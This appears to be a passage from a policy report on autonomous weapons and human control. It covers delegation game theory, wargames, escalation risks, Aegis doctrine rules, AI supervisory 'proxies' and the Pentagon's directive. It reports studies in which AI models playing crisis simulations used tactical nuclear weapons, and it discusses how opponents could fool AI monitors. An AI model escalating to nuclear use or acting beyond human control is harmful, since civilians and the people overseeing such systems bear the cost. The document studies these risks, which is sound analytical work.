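A state's estimate of how reliable its own software is determines which of the two games it thinks it is playing. The cut of 1.5 could represent a 15 per cent chance of an accident that reduces the payoff by 10. If the state's planners put the chance at 5 per cent, they will expect a lone delegator to get 3.5, and delegation will again look better whatever the rival does. This holds for any estimate below 10 per cent. Overconfident engineers could therefore remove the case for restraint even if the rival's behaviour and the state's beliefs about the rival stay the same.

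The second game also assumes that accidents hurt a state mainly when it alone delegates. If the same penalty of 1.5 applied when both delegate, each would get 0.5, less than the 1 from restraining alone, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the opponent did. Accidents might hurt a lone delegator more if allies and voters blamed the first state to kill civilians in this way but excused one that was only matching its opponent, though nobody has measured whether they would.

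Real states also have more than two options. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), expected Russia not to match American autonomous weapons, because it was short of money and had rarely answered an American advantage in kind. He thought it would rely more on nuclear weapons and on hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can manoeuvre. Russia has since used cheap drones in combat that may choose their own targets, so his forecast was at least partly wrong. But Russia's immediate problem was Ukrainian jamming, which would have pushed it towards autonomy even if the United States had renounced autonomous weapons.

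### Why states misjudge each other

A state that refrained from using autonomous weapons would find it hard to prove. Inspectors can count missiles, but an operator could switch a drone to autonomous mode after the inspectors leave. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, pointed out in 2020 that much of the relevant technology is civilian or purely software, which makes arms control much harder than for nuclear weapons.

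In the second game, inspections are useful only if they catch enough violators. Suppose a state is 60 per cent sure that its rival is exercising restraint, and an inspection finds nothing wrong. If inspections catch half of all violators and never wrongly flag a restrained state, the clean result raises the state's confidence to 75 per cent, which is enough for it to choose restraint too. If they catch only one violator in ten, its confidence rises to just 62.5 per cent, and delegation still looks better.

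Demonstrations have the opposite effect. In another invented case, a state is 75 per cent sure that its rival is restrained, and then the rival shows a drone swarm on television. Half of all restrained rivals would stage such a show, as would 90 per cent of delegating ones. Out of 1,000 rivals, 375 restrained ones and 225 delegating ones would stage it. The chance that the rival is restrained has therefore fallen to 62.5 per cent. The rival is still probably restrained, but the state now does better by delegating.

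Officials also exaggerate. Laird quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 claim that the leader in AI will rule the world, and a Russian research official's boast that robots would gradually replace human fighters and act faster and more accurately. Western experts at the time judged Russia to be well behind the United States and China. According to Laird, China's armed forces feared falling a generation behind the Americans, while the Pentagon wanted AI to overcome Chinese and Russian defences. Each side could sincerely say its own programme was catching up. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that changing perceptions of who is more powerful could themselves lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict widens without any leader intending it.

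States can misjudge their own machines too. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a cycle in how people assess a new technology. Early on, they often overestimate it, so they check it less and miss its errors. Later it may improve faster than they realize, and they trust it too little. In the two-state game, a force in the first phase underestimates the harm from accidents and delegates too readily. Horowitz wants forces to reach a third phase in which expectations match performance, but they may have to decide whether to delegate before then.

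A cautious planner tends to resolve all these doubts by assuming the worst about her rival. If the rival turns out to be restrained, she has wasted some money and taken some risk, and few people will notice, whereas if she wrongly assumes restraint, her side may lose ships. The rival's planner has the same incentives and will treat her precautions as evidence about her side's intentions.

### Pressure from within

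A state might remove people from decisions even without a rival to copy. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect the main cause to be AI's own success. If AI helps soldiers, commanders will want it to do more, and with each further success the person will move from deciding to supervising, and finally to being a "killswitch operator" who watches a system that is always on.

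They compare this with hand-to-hand fighting, in which two opponents first assess each other and then exchange blows by trained reflex. They think people will keep a role in the assessment longer than in the exchange, where stopping to think is dangerous. As AI gets better at assessment, they expect people to lose that role too.

The evidence that a commander sees will usually favour the next step towards autonomy. If an officer wrongly refuses a shot and a missile gets through, the mistake is obvious and investigators will ask why she hesitated, but if she prevents an accident, there is no wreckage to investigate. A long record of success can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Software that makes a serious mistake in one of every 100 engagements, on average, still has about a one-in-20 chance of completing 300 in a row without one. A force that removed its officer after 300 successes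 could therefore be relying on software with that error rate.

Feldman and colleagues consider full automation inevitable unless a treaty prevents it. That seems too strong, because their account of the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system includes an alternative. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors prepares packages that set how the system may behave in its semi-automated and fully automated modes, and the captain later activates one of them. The machine's abilities didn't determine how much authority it received. Still, any board or captain can come under the pressure that Feldman and colleagues describe.

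### How a clash can outrun its leaders

Suppose states A and B have both let software decide when to fire, and their uncrewed patrols meet at sea. A drone from A swerves to avoid a collision, and B's software classifies the manoeuvre as an attack and jams the drone. A's software is programmed to treat jamming as the start of an attack, so it fires at the jammer, and B's software fires back. The machines have all done what their designers intended, but neither government has decided to fight.

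Whether the clash grows depends on how strongly each side responds. In a hypothetical example, A's software answers any attack with 50 per cent more force than it received, and B's answers with 20 per cent less. B's engineers test their software against a copy of itself, find that the force falls to about 1 per cent of its original level after 20 replies, and conclude that the software reduces escalation. Against A's software, though, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so after 20 replies it is about six times the original. B could not have discovered this without knowing A's rules, which are secret.

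If each reply takes two seconds, those 20 replies take 40 seconds, too short for either government to learn about the clash, let alone stop it. If officers on each side took an hour over every reply, the clash would grow just as much, but over 20 hours, and someone could telephone the other capital or order the ships to turn around. Faster machines therefore leave people less time to change the rules, though they don't make a clash grow more with each reply. The people on watch may also not understand what is happening. Breaking Defense, reporting on a wargame with large uncrewed forces on both sides, noted that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link is working.

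Laird describes further dangers in a confrontation between the United States and Russia. A state that expects a sudden attack by autonomous weapons may strike first because it fears having to strike second with a much weaker force. Machines may also misread signals. People who slow their attacks may be offering a pause for talks, but a weapon programmed to exploit every opportunity could treat the lull as a chance to attack harder.

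Russia might also mistake the aim of a conventional attack. In Laird's hypothetical war around 2030, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea, to help drive out an invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same kinds of defences and command networks, so Moscow could think the attack was the start of a campaign to disarm it. It might then use nuclear weapons while it still could. This could happen even if every swarm worked perfectly and a person had approved every target.

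Writers on the subject often compare a fast, unintended war to the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. According to Keating's summary of Scharre's book *Army of None*, trading programs reacted to one another without human intervention, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 per cent of its value within minutes, then regained it in less than an hour. Keating calls the military equivalent a "flash war".

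The comparison is useful because no single program had to fail for the market to crash. But a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, and all the traders answer to the same regulator, which can demand their records afterwards. Two states at war have no equivalent of either. Fighting also causes permanent losses of ships and crews, whereas prices can recover within an hour.

The analogy to automated trading fits jamming and cyber attacks best, because software can repeat them almost as quickly and cheaply as a trading program can sell again. It fits missile exchanges less well and ground war least, because the slower pace gives leaders more time to intervene.

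### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND researchers Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues describe a wargame about this risk. In the scenario, which Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every country had AI and autonomous systems. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used those settings to signal how determined they were.

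In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyber attack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the AI that advised Chinese commanders, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

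China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game.

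China fired a large salvo of missiles at the allied fleet, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The game ended there, but the American side said it would next have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

Before the game, Wong and her colleagues wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. She said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", and that the machines escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage. The report lists inadvertent escalation, caused by the speed of autonomous systems, among the game's results. It also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

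The sequence of moves supports the point about signals more clearly than the point about speed. The AI's one-ship blockade baffled the Americans, and China may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft was a low-risk way to apply pressure. But the step that killed people came after the United States and Japan had decided that China's behaviour was no longer acceptable, and according to the Sasakawa account, people made most of the decisions on their side. The most autonomous setting in the game, used for missile defences during an exercise, provoked no reaction.

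One game can show that experienced people find a chain of events believable and reveal a problem nobody had thought of, such as a blockade whose purpose the other side can't work out. But it can't show how likely those events are, because different players might have ignored the blockade or negotiated after losing the aircraft. Wong and colleagues call their work exploratory and recommend more games with other scenarios. To isolate the effect of autonomy, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without it.

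### What newer games add

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, came closer to such an experiment. They recruited 214 national security experts and had them advise the American president, in 48 teams, during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. A carrier strike group faced many small Chinese militia vessels, and the Americans had a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether teams were told that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew had a lot of training or little. After each team had recommended rules for the weapon's use, the script had the president use it anyway, and it misfired and caused casualties among the militia. China then tried either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

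China's behaviour had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. This suggests that after an accident, leaders may care more about what the other side does next than about the quality of the machine. The result also fits badly with the two-state game, in which better information about accidents should change a state's choice. However, only about 12 teams received each combination of accuracy and training, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Because the accident happened whatever the teams recommended, the experiment tested how people react to a malfunction rather than how often delegation causes one.

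Keating took part in a similar game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in the autumn of 2025. His group played senior Chinese military leaders who could switch on an AI that coordinated the defences of all their ships in the region and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. The group required a person to give the final order to fire. In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American sailors or soldiers, and the two countries came close to war. Every group in the exercise kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

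This is some evidence that fear of a rival does not automatically lead to delegation. But the players were American congressional-style staffers and China specialists in a Washington conference room, and Chinese commanders with ships to lose might choose differently.

Other researchers have let AI models play or advise, with conflicting results. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from NSI at George Mason University, compared a human security council's decisions with an AI's recommendations in a simulated Taiwan crisis. The people threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted shipping through the strait, while the AI's advice was more reactive and defensive. By contrast, chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Kenneth Payne's simulations.

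League and Dawson (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. If the objective caused the change, a designer's instructions may matter more than any aggressiveness built into the model. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they say they can't tell what made the difference.

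Games between chatbots are weak evidence of how human leaders would behave. An essay in War on the Rocks describes the results of traditional wargames as human data, because players bring their own knowledge, careers and attitudes to risk. Running more games with the same AI model doesn't solve this problem because every copy has the same biases, as League and Dawson point out.

### Does autonomy make war more likely?

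Scharre and Laird worry mainly that machines will act too fast or misunderstand each other, but other dangers arise when the machines work well. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Keating that if AI let the United States win quickly in a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar, imagined an AI battle manager that replaces a failed long-range missile launch with a shot from a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The choice would be efficient, but it could leave China seconds instead of minutes to work out whether it is under nuclear attack.

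The opposing argument is that delegation can deter. In a 2019 paper that Keating describes, Horowitz imagined President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with machines programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to pass. Soviet leaders who doubted Kennedy would risk nuclear war might have believed his machines would fire. Cold War strategists compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

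A government can't see a software setting the way the other driver can see a steering wheel fly out of a window, so it may think the threat is a bluff. The machine would also have to handle incidents its programmers hadn't foreseen. During the real crisis, a Soviet submarine captain nearly fired a nuclear torpedo while under American depth charges and out of contact with Moscow. Horowitz thought few things matter more to militaries in a crisis than knowing what is happening and controlling decisions, which is a reason to doubt that leaders would choose such a blockade.

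Horowitz (2026), writing mainly about nuclear weapons, argues that AI could either undermine stability or make leaders more cautious, and that much depends on how confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that doubts it could retaliate may accept risks from automation that a confident state has little reason to take. The Soviet Perimeter system fits this pattern. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders, although experts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service.

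The best-known argument for keeping a person involved also comes from the Soviet Union. In 1983 its warning system indicated an American nuclear attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a future officer might trust a more impressive machine, but acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet about how states will use AI in their nuclear forces. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise sees much hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence.

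Autonomous weapons can keep soldiers out of danger, and Laird accepts that they should reduce casualties. A government that has lost only a drone is also under less pressure to retaliate. But weaker pressure to retaliate can make a first attack more tempting, as it may have done when China sank the empty cargo ship in RAND's game. Wong and colleagues found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. One likely reason is that a government shows it is serious when it puts its own people at risk.

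According to the Sasakawa account, RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can stop to think and losing a machine is less serious than losing a person. It considered the reverse arrangement most dangerous, with machines making the decisions and people exposed to attack. In the game, the United States and Japan mostly used the safer arrangement, while China mostly used the more dangerous one. But the safer arrangement left the two allies reacting to China, which largely decided when the conflict would escalate.

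## Keeping human control when no one can approve each shot

When a fight leaves no time for people to approve each shot, they can often decide beforehand. Each decision then covers a stretch of ground, an hour or a group of incoming missiles rather than a single shot. The weapon acts within limits a commander has set: which kinds of target it may attack, where, for how long, how many times and under what conditions it must stop.

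In a hypothetical example, a commander wants six drones to attack armoured vehicles on abandoned farmland, where jamming will cut their radio links. She spends 20 minutes studying a recent image of the fields, the positions of her own patrols and reports about civilians who may have stayed. She then authorises attacks on tanks only, inside a box 4 km by 3 km, between 2:00 and 2:40 a.m., with one attack per drone. The drones must break off if their cameras detect people on foot. This gives her more than three minutes per attack, far longer than she would have if she approved each one just before the drone's dive.

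These limits cap the harm without making any single attack more accurate. If the software picks a wrong target one time in ten, six attacks would produce an average of 0.6 mistakes, and sixty would produce an average of six. The commander also can't allow for anything that happens after she signs the order. If a farmer comes back at 2:15 and starts his excavator, his safety depends on the software telling the excavator from a tank.

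### Rules that Aegis crews write before they sail

The US Navy has worked this way for decades with Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, which can track more than 100 targets at once (U.S. Navy, *AEGIS Weapon System*, 2021). *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes how a crew prepares the system. Before a deployment, the crew collects information about likely threats in the region. Operators then write "doctrine statements", if-then rules about the objects on the radar, and load them into the ship's computer. A rule can refer to an object's position, height, course and speed, and to its reply when the ship asks it to identify itself.

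A simplified, invented rule might have the system treat an object as a missile and assign an interceptor if the object is flying towards the ship below 50 metres at more than 600 metres per second and sends no friendly reply. Crews should update their rules when the ship moves to another region, because the threats there may differ.

The crew also decides how much the computer may do on its own. Aegis can detect an object, classify it, choose a weapon and launch without human action while people watch and can intervene. In normal use, though, the Navy requires a person to approve the launch. A key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch can also disable the missile launchers. The same ship can therefore have a person in the loop or on the loop, depending on its settings.

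Phalanx, the ship's last-ditch gun, needs even less human input. It searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then checks whether it has destroyed them, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). An older official description, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, adds that it stops firing by itself. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a training text, describes two main modes. In automatic mode the gun does all of this alone, and in manual mode it displays "recommend fire" and an operator pulls the trigger. A manual override lets the operator break off an engagement.

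The override leaves little time to correct a mistake. If the gun opens fire at 2 km, for example, a missile flying at 300 metres per second arrives in under 7 seconds, and one flying at 900 arrives in about 2. An operator would have about as long to stop the gun if it had mistaken a friendly jet for a missile. The captain's earlier decision to switch on automatic mode matters more than the override, because she can consider who else is flying nearby. Firing at a false target would also waste ammunition, since the gun's 1,550 rounds last about 21 seconds at its full rate of fire.

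Montgomery, a naval officer, interviewed Aegis operators about why they keep a person in the decision to launch. They felt that the decision to kill belonged to the ship's commanding officer, and they didn't trust the system enough to let it fire unprompted. They didn't fully understand how their own rules interacted, and they knew that coastlines and turbulent air can make a radar show objects that aren't there or miss real ones. The number of possible conflicts between rules grows quickly, from 45 pairs with ten rules to 435 with thirty. Montgomery names only one interviewee, a former air-defence instructor, so other crews may see it differently.

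She thinks the human break is becoming dangerous as missiles get faster. Her paper opens with a fictional American destroyer near a Chinese-held reef, set to require human permission to fire because an accidental launch could start a conflict. By the time the crew sounds the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away. The story isn't evidence, but it illustrates a real weakness of deciding in advance. The captain's setting was sensible for a peacetime patrol but wrong on the evening of the attack. Keeping the ship on automatic fire at all times would have prepared it for the attack, but would have risked shooting down an innocent aircraft on every other evening.

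### Why the open sea suits this better than a city

If-then rules work when a few measurements separate targets from everything else. An object 5 metres above the waves, heading for a warship at 900 metres per second, is almost certainly a missile. A missile has no crew, so destroying it kills no one. In a city, a man's speed and direction don't show whether he is carrying an anti-tank weapon or a drainpipe, or what he means to do with it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, notes that AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent".

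Conditions in a city also change faster than the rules do. A street that was empty when the commander signed the order may be full of children when school ends.

American forces make a similar distinction between two versions of the same gun. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, lists the land-based C-RAM as an adaptation of Phalanx. At sea, Phalanx can fire without approval, but C-RAM's operator has to authorise each engagement, even though its targets are also projectiles with nobody on board. One likely reason is that friendly aircraft use the airspace around a base.

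Some stretches of sea are almost as difficult. A slower missile flies at roughly the speed of a jet aircraft, so the rule has to distinguish them by height and course. Using similar criteria, a Patriot computer misidentified a descending Tornado as a missile. The airliner that the Vincennes shot down was flying over the Persian Gulf. Rules set in advance therefore suit places with few other aircraft and good information about them, and many coasts and straits don't meet those conditions.

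### Maps with an expiry time

The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an article by Michael Carey of the American Society for AI, tries to extend the Aegis method to land. Most attack drones in Ukraine still need a person to choose the target, so Carey goes too far when he says the war there has made human approval of every attack "effectively dead." He is more convincing when he argues that a drone has to carry its instructions from the start, because a commander can't send new ones once its link is jammed.

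In his scheme, staff divide the battlefield into cells. Each cell has a risk rating, a limit on autonomy and a period when its permission is valid. Each type of drone has a certified rating for how reliably it performs a particular task. In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone may attack a defined class of target on its own. In a cell with a hospital, either the drone needs a higher rating or a person has to decide. The drone switches rules without needing a radio message when it crosses a boundary or its clock reaches a set time.

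A drone can apply the right rules only if it knows where it is. Suppose its position error grows by 20 metres a minute without satellite navigation. After 15 minutes it may be 300 metres off, so a boundary 200 metres from a hospital no longer protects the patients. Carey would not certify such a drone for cells that need more precision. Commanders could also widen the margins around protected buildings, but in a dense city these might cover the whole map.

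Armies already use areas in which they permit or forbid fire for a set time, so officers would not have to learn a wholly new system. Investigators could also find out who had classified a cell, when, and on what information. But the information may be poor. A cell based on the database behind the Minab strike would have listed the school as military, even with a record of who classified it and when. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome maps that it drafts, provided people make the decision. An officer who had to approve 200 such cells in an hour would have 18 seconds for each, so the problem of rushed approval would move from targets to maps.

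The expiry time matters because information gets old. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter a cell at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that at least one has entered since the last check is:

*chance = 1 − e^(−time since the check / average time between vehicles)*

This gives 3 per cent after 10 minutes, 12 per cent after 40 minutes and 55 per cent after four hours. Short permissions are much safer, but someone has to check the cell again before each renewal, and a jammed drone can't receive the result. Carey wants a drone to switch to its most restrictive mode when its permission runs out. An opponent who learned how long permissions usually last could hide until they expire. Expiry protects only against forgotten permissions, because a tired officer can renew one without checking the cell.

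### Raids, vetoes and lost links

Approving the response to a raid as a whole keeps a human decision and takes much less time than approving each shot. In the earlier salvo example, it cut the expected loss from four ships to about one. The US Navy already judges some defences by their performance against a whole raid. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, refers to a "Probability of Raid Annihilation" requirement for the self-defence of the Navy's newer destroyers. This is a demanding standard, because a ship with a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of eight missiles, independently of the others, has only a 66 per cent chance of stopping them all.

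It is difficult to define what the officer has approved. Suppose she authorises fire at eight missiles coming from the north, and 20 seconds later a ninth object appears behind them. It could be another missile or a friendly jet. If her approval covers everything in that direction, the ship fires at the object even if it is a jet. If it covers only the eight objects she saw, she must decide again, which takes a few seconds but prevents the ship from automatically treating the ninth object as a missile. An attacker could exploit this narrower approval by sending missiles in several small waves.

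On-the-loop control gives the operator a veto, an arrangement Cowen and Williams (2021) call "management by exception" in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* Except when almost no time remains, they prefer "management by consent", in which the operator has to say yes, because it keeps the operator involved. Suppose an operator with a veto is looking at the right screen for 70 per cent of the wrong shots and recognises 60 per cent of those in time. Her veto then stops only 42 per cent of the wrong shots.

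Cowen and Williams add that software can hide the signs that would prompt an objection. In their example, seaweed gets caught around an uncrewed boat's propeller. The software raises the engine's power to hold the boat's speed, so everything looks normal until the engine reaches its limit and the boat suddenly fails. They want the system to warn its supervisor while it is still compensating. A drone could similarly report that its picture was getting worse before it stopped recognising vehicles, although this would give a busy operator one more message to read.

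An operator can't veto an attack once the link to the drone is lost, so the drone needs a rule for what to do then. It could fly home or keep searching unsupervised. A middle option is to let it finish an attack on a target that a person has already marked, but forbid it to start another. This is close to how terminal guidance works in Ukraine. It is fairly safe when the remaining flight takes 10 seconds, but much less safe when it takes 10 minutes, because the target may have driven into a village by then. Underwater, the link can be lost for a whole mission. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, a project on uncrewed vessels, lists long distances and long missions among the limits on an operator's control.

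The distinction between reversible and irreversible actions, familiar from cyber defence, can also guide what a ship automates. According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, the US Navy's defence system for ships without Aegis can either recommend an engagement or automatically fire weapons, jam the missile and release decoys. A navy could therefore automate only the jamming and decoys. But an action that seems harmless to the side taking it may alarm the other. Automatic jamming or a sudden swerve set off the invented clash between two uncrewed patrols. Decoys also run out, and jamming can disrupt a force's own radios.

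### A minimum of five seconds

Where a person does approve each target, the five-second legal minimum mentioned earlier would guarantee some time to decide. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that commanders who waive it be required to notify Congress, and that whoever removes the pause have to justify doing so. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum time.

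The figure comes mainly from research on drivers taking back control from automated cars. According to ARI's summary, people need about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of the situation and keep learning useful things until about seven seconds. The comparison with weapons operators is loose, because a driver looks up at a familiar kind of scene, while an operator sees symbols that show software's interpretation of the situation.

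ARI's upper limit of ten seconds has weaker support. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the limit on research in which people identified targets less well when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. This shows that old data does harm, but not that taking ten seconds to think does. Both ARI publications also say that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds before the Tornado was hit, while the RAF inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

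In five seconds an operator can read a label and notice one obvious mismatch, such as a "missile" flying slowly at 10,000 metres or a bus that the software has called a truck. She can't call another unit, open a second database or wait for a new picture. ARI imagines a naval officer whose screen shows 94 per cent confidence in a target, and who has no time to ask what the other 6 per cent contains. A five-second pause wouldn't give her time to find out. If three recommendations appear together and their five-second pauses run at the same time, she has less than two seconds for each, which is below ARI's threshold for minimal awareness. A useful law would have to make the pauses run one after another.

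The effect of requiring a five-second approval before every shot depends on the decision window. Two fighters that need 100 seconds to meet would lose a twentieth of that time. At half a mile, a dogfighting aircraft has about a second and a half, so the delay would prevent most shots. Against the 900-metre-per-second missile in the earlier example, it would take more than a third of the 12-second window. In the salvo example, each ship would fire one fewer interceptor, and four missiles would get through.

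ARI avoids these last two cases by exempting defences against projectiles in flight, and concedes that the pause would be a disadvantage against an opponent whose weapons engage at machine speed. The pause is least disadvantageous in slower engagements, but a careful check in those usually takes far longer than five seconds. The main benefit of the rule would be to stop a weapon from firing the instant it makes a recommendation, and an operator from approving one by reflex.

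### Supervisors that are also machines

Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024), in *War Elephants*, propose a way to supervise weapons that act too fast for people or are out of contact. They divide the work as ancient armies did with war elephants, when a driver controlled the animal and soldiers fought from its back. A soldier would direct the weapons while a specialist operator monitored the AI. The operator would look for signs of trouble, such as chaotic or suspiciously simple activity inside the neural network, rather than judge each target. She could then switch to a model with different training or turn the AI off.

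Because jamming can cut off this operator too, AI "proxies" near the weapons would learn from her during simulations and live training, and supervise the weapons when she couldn't. A conventional program with fixed rules would back up the proxies. It could order a weapon to withdraw if the weapon had contradictory information or had gone too long without human supervision. If the same anomaly appeared in a large share of the weapons, they would all have to stop fighting.

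A supervising AI model placed next to the weapon would work at machine speed and need no link to headquarters. Using several models with different training would also make it harder for an opponent to disable a whole fleet with one trick.

But the force would then rely on the proxy, which is another trained model. It learns from what operators did in training, but the weapon is most likely to go wrong in situations nobody practised. If the same smoke or decoy causes both to fail, the proxy will raise no alarm. It will also raise false alarms. Suppose that 5 engagements in 1,000 are abnormal, and that the proxy catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 2 per cent of the normal ones. It will raise about 24 alarms, of which 20 are false. A commander who keeps losing drones to needless withdrawals will be tempted to make the proxy less sensitive.

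An opponent could cause false alarms deliberately. Feldman and colleagues recount that the defenders of Megara in 266 BC drove burning pigs at the besiegers' elephants, which panicked and fled. A modern defender might look for a trigger that makes every proxy order a retreat. The paper reports no experiment testing how often proxies catch real faults or how easily people could fool them. When the link is down, no person can intervene, so by the usual definition people are out of the loop, even with the proxy as an extra safety device. Feldman and colleagues nevertheless think the arrangement preserves the spirit of having a human in the loop.

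### Matching the method to the fight

The table roughly matches these methods to the conditions they suit. Where many civilians are nearby and the link is unreliable, none of them replaces a person, and the weapon should not start a new lethal attack.

| Method | Decision window | Risk to civilians | Reliability of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target, with a five-second minimum | tens of seconds or more; much longer where mistakes are likely | low to high, if there is time for a real check | must hold until approval |
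| Approval of a whole raid | about 10 seconds to a minute | low, with few other aircraft nearby | must hold until approval |
| Veto | several seconds to a minute | low | must hold until the last moment for stopping the shot |
| Rules set in advance with automatic fire, as on Aegis and Phalanx | too short for any approval | low, as on the open sea | no remote link needed, because the crew is on board |
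| Map cell with an expiry time | any, because the decision comes before launch | low and unlikely to change before expiry | can fail after launch |
| Finishing only attacks that a person has approved | long enough to mark the target | low to moderate, if the remaining flight is short | can fail after approval |
| Automatic jamming, decoys and evasion | down to a fraction of a second | usually low, apart from escalation and interference | not needed |
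| AI proxies, in addition to fixed limits | too short for a person | low, until tests show how well they work | can fail for a limited time |

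## What US policy and international talks require of human control

US policy does not prohibit any of these methods in principle, even the use of weapons that attack with nobody able to intervene, but some need approval from senior officials first. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others, but states have not agreed on a treaty specifically about them.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

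The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for the United States. It requires both to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or specify when they must exercise that judgment. An officer can do so by approving a single shot, or by choosing an area, a time limit and a kind of target before launch.

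The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop, and it sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons.

The commander who sent six drones to attack tanks on abandoned farmland authorised attacks on a class of target, not on particular tanks, so her drones are autonomous weapons under the directive. She doesn't have to approve each attack, but the drones must complete their attacks within the time and area she intended, or else break off or get more input from an operator. Jammed drones can't contact an operator, so they would have to break off.

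The armed services must test such weapons in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. Operators need controls they can understand, feedback on what the weapon is doing, and a clear way to switch its functions on and off. Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

The directive allows for some mistakes. Its glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so the text alone doesn't show whether 10 or 100 mistaken attacks in 10,000 would be too many.

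Most offensive autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require both approvals again. A drone approved for hunting tanks on farmland would probably need a new review before a unit could use it against trucks in a city.

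The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. The directive's general requirements for testing and human judgment still apply after a waiver, but the reviewing officials no longer check that they are met.

### The exemption for supervised defence

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets;
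- supervised autonomous weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks";
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that select equipment as their targets. The four ships in the earlier salvo example could therefore fire at incoming missiles automatically without a senior review, as long as their crews could step in. A gun that picked out people climbing a base's fence wouldn't be exempt. The directive doesn't ban it, but the senior officials would have to approve it.

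Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary tests and legal reviews. The acquisition rules must also require officials to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before development and again before it enters service.

The exemption has two weaknesses. The directive sets no minimum time for a supervisor to step in, so a weapon can count as supervised even if its operator has too little time to intervene. Limiting targets to equipment also does not protect people inside that equipment. The Patriot crew in Kuwait believed they were shooting at a missile, so such a limit would not have protected the two men in the Tornado.

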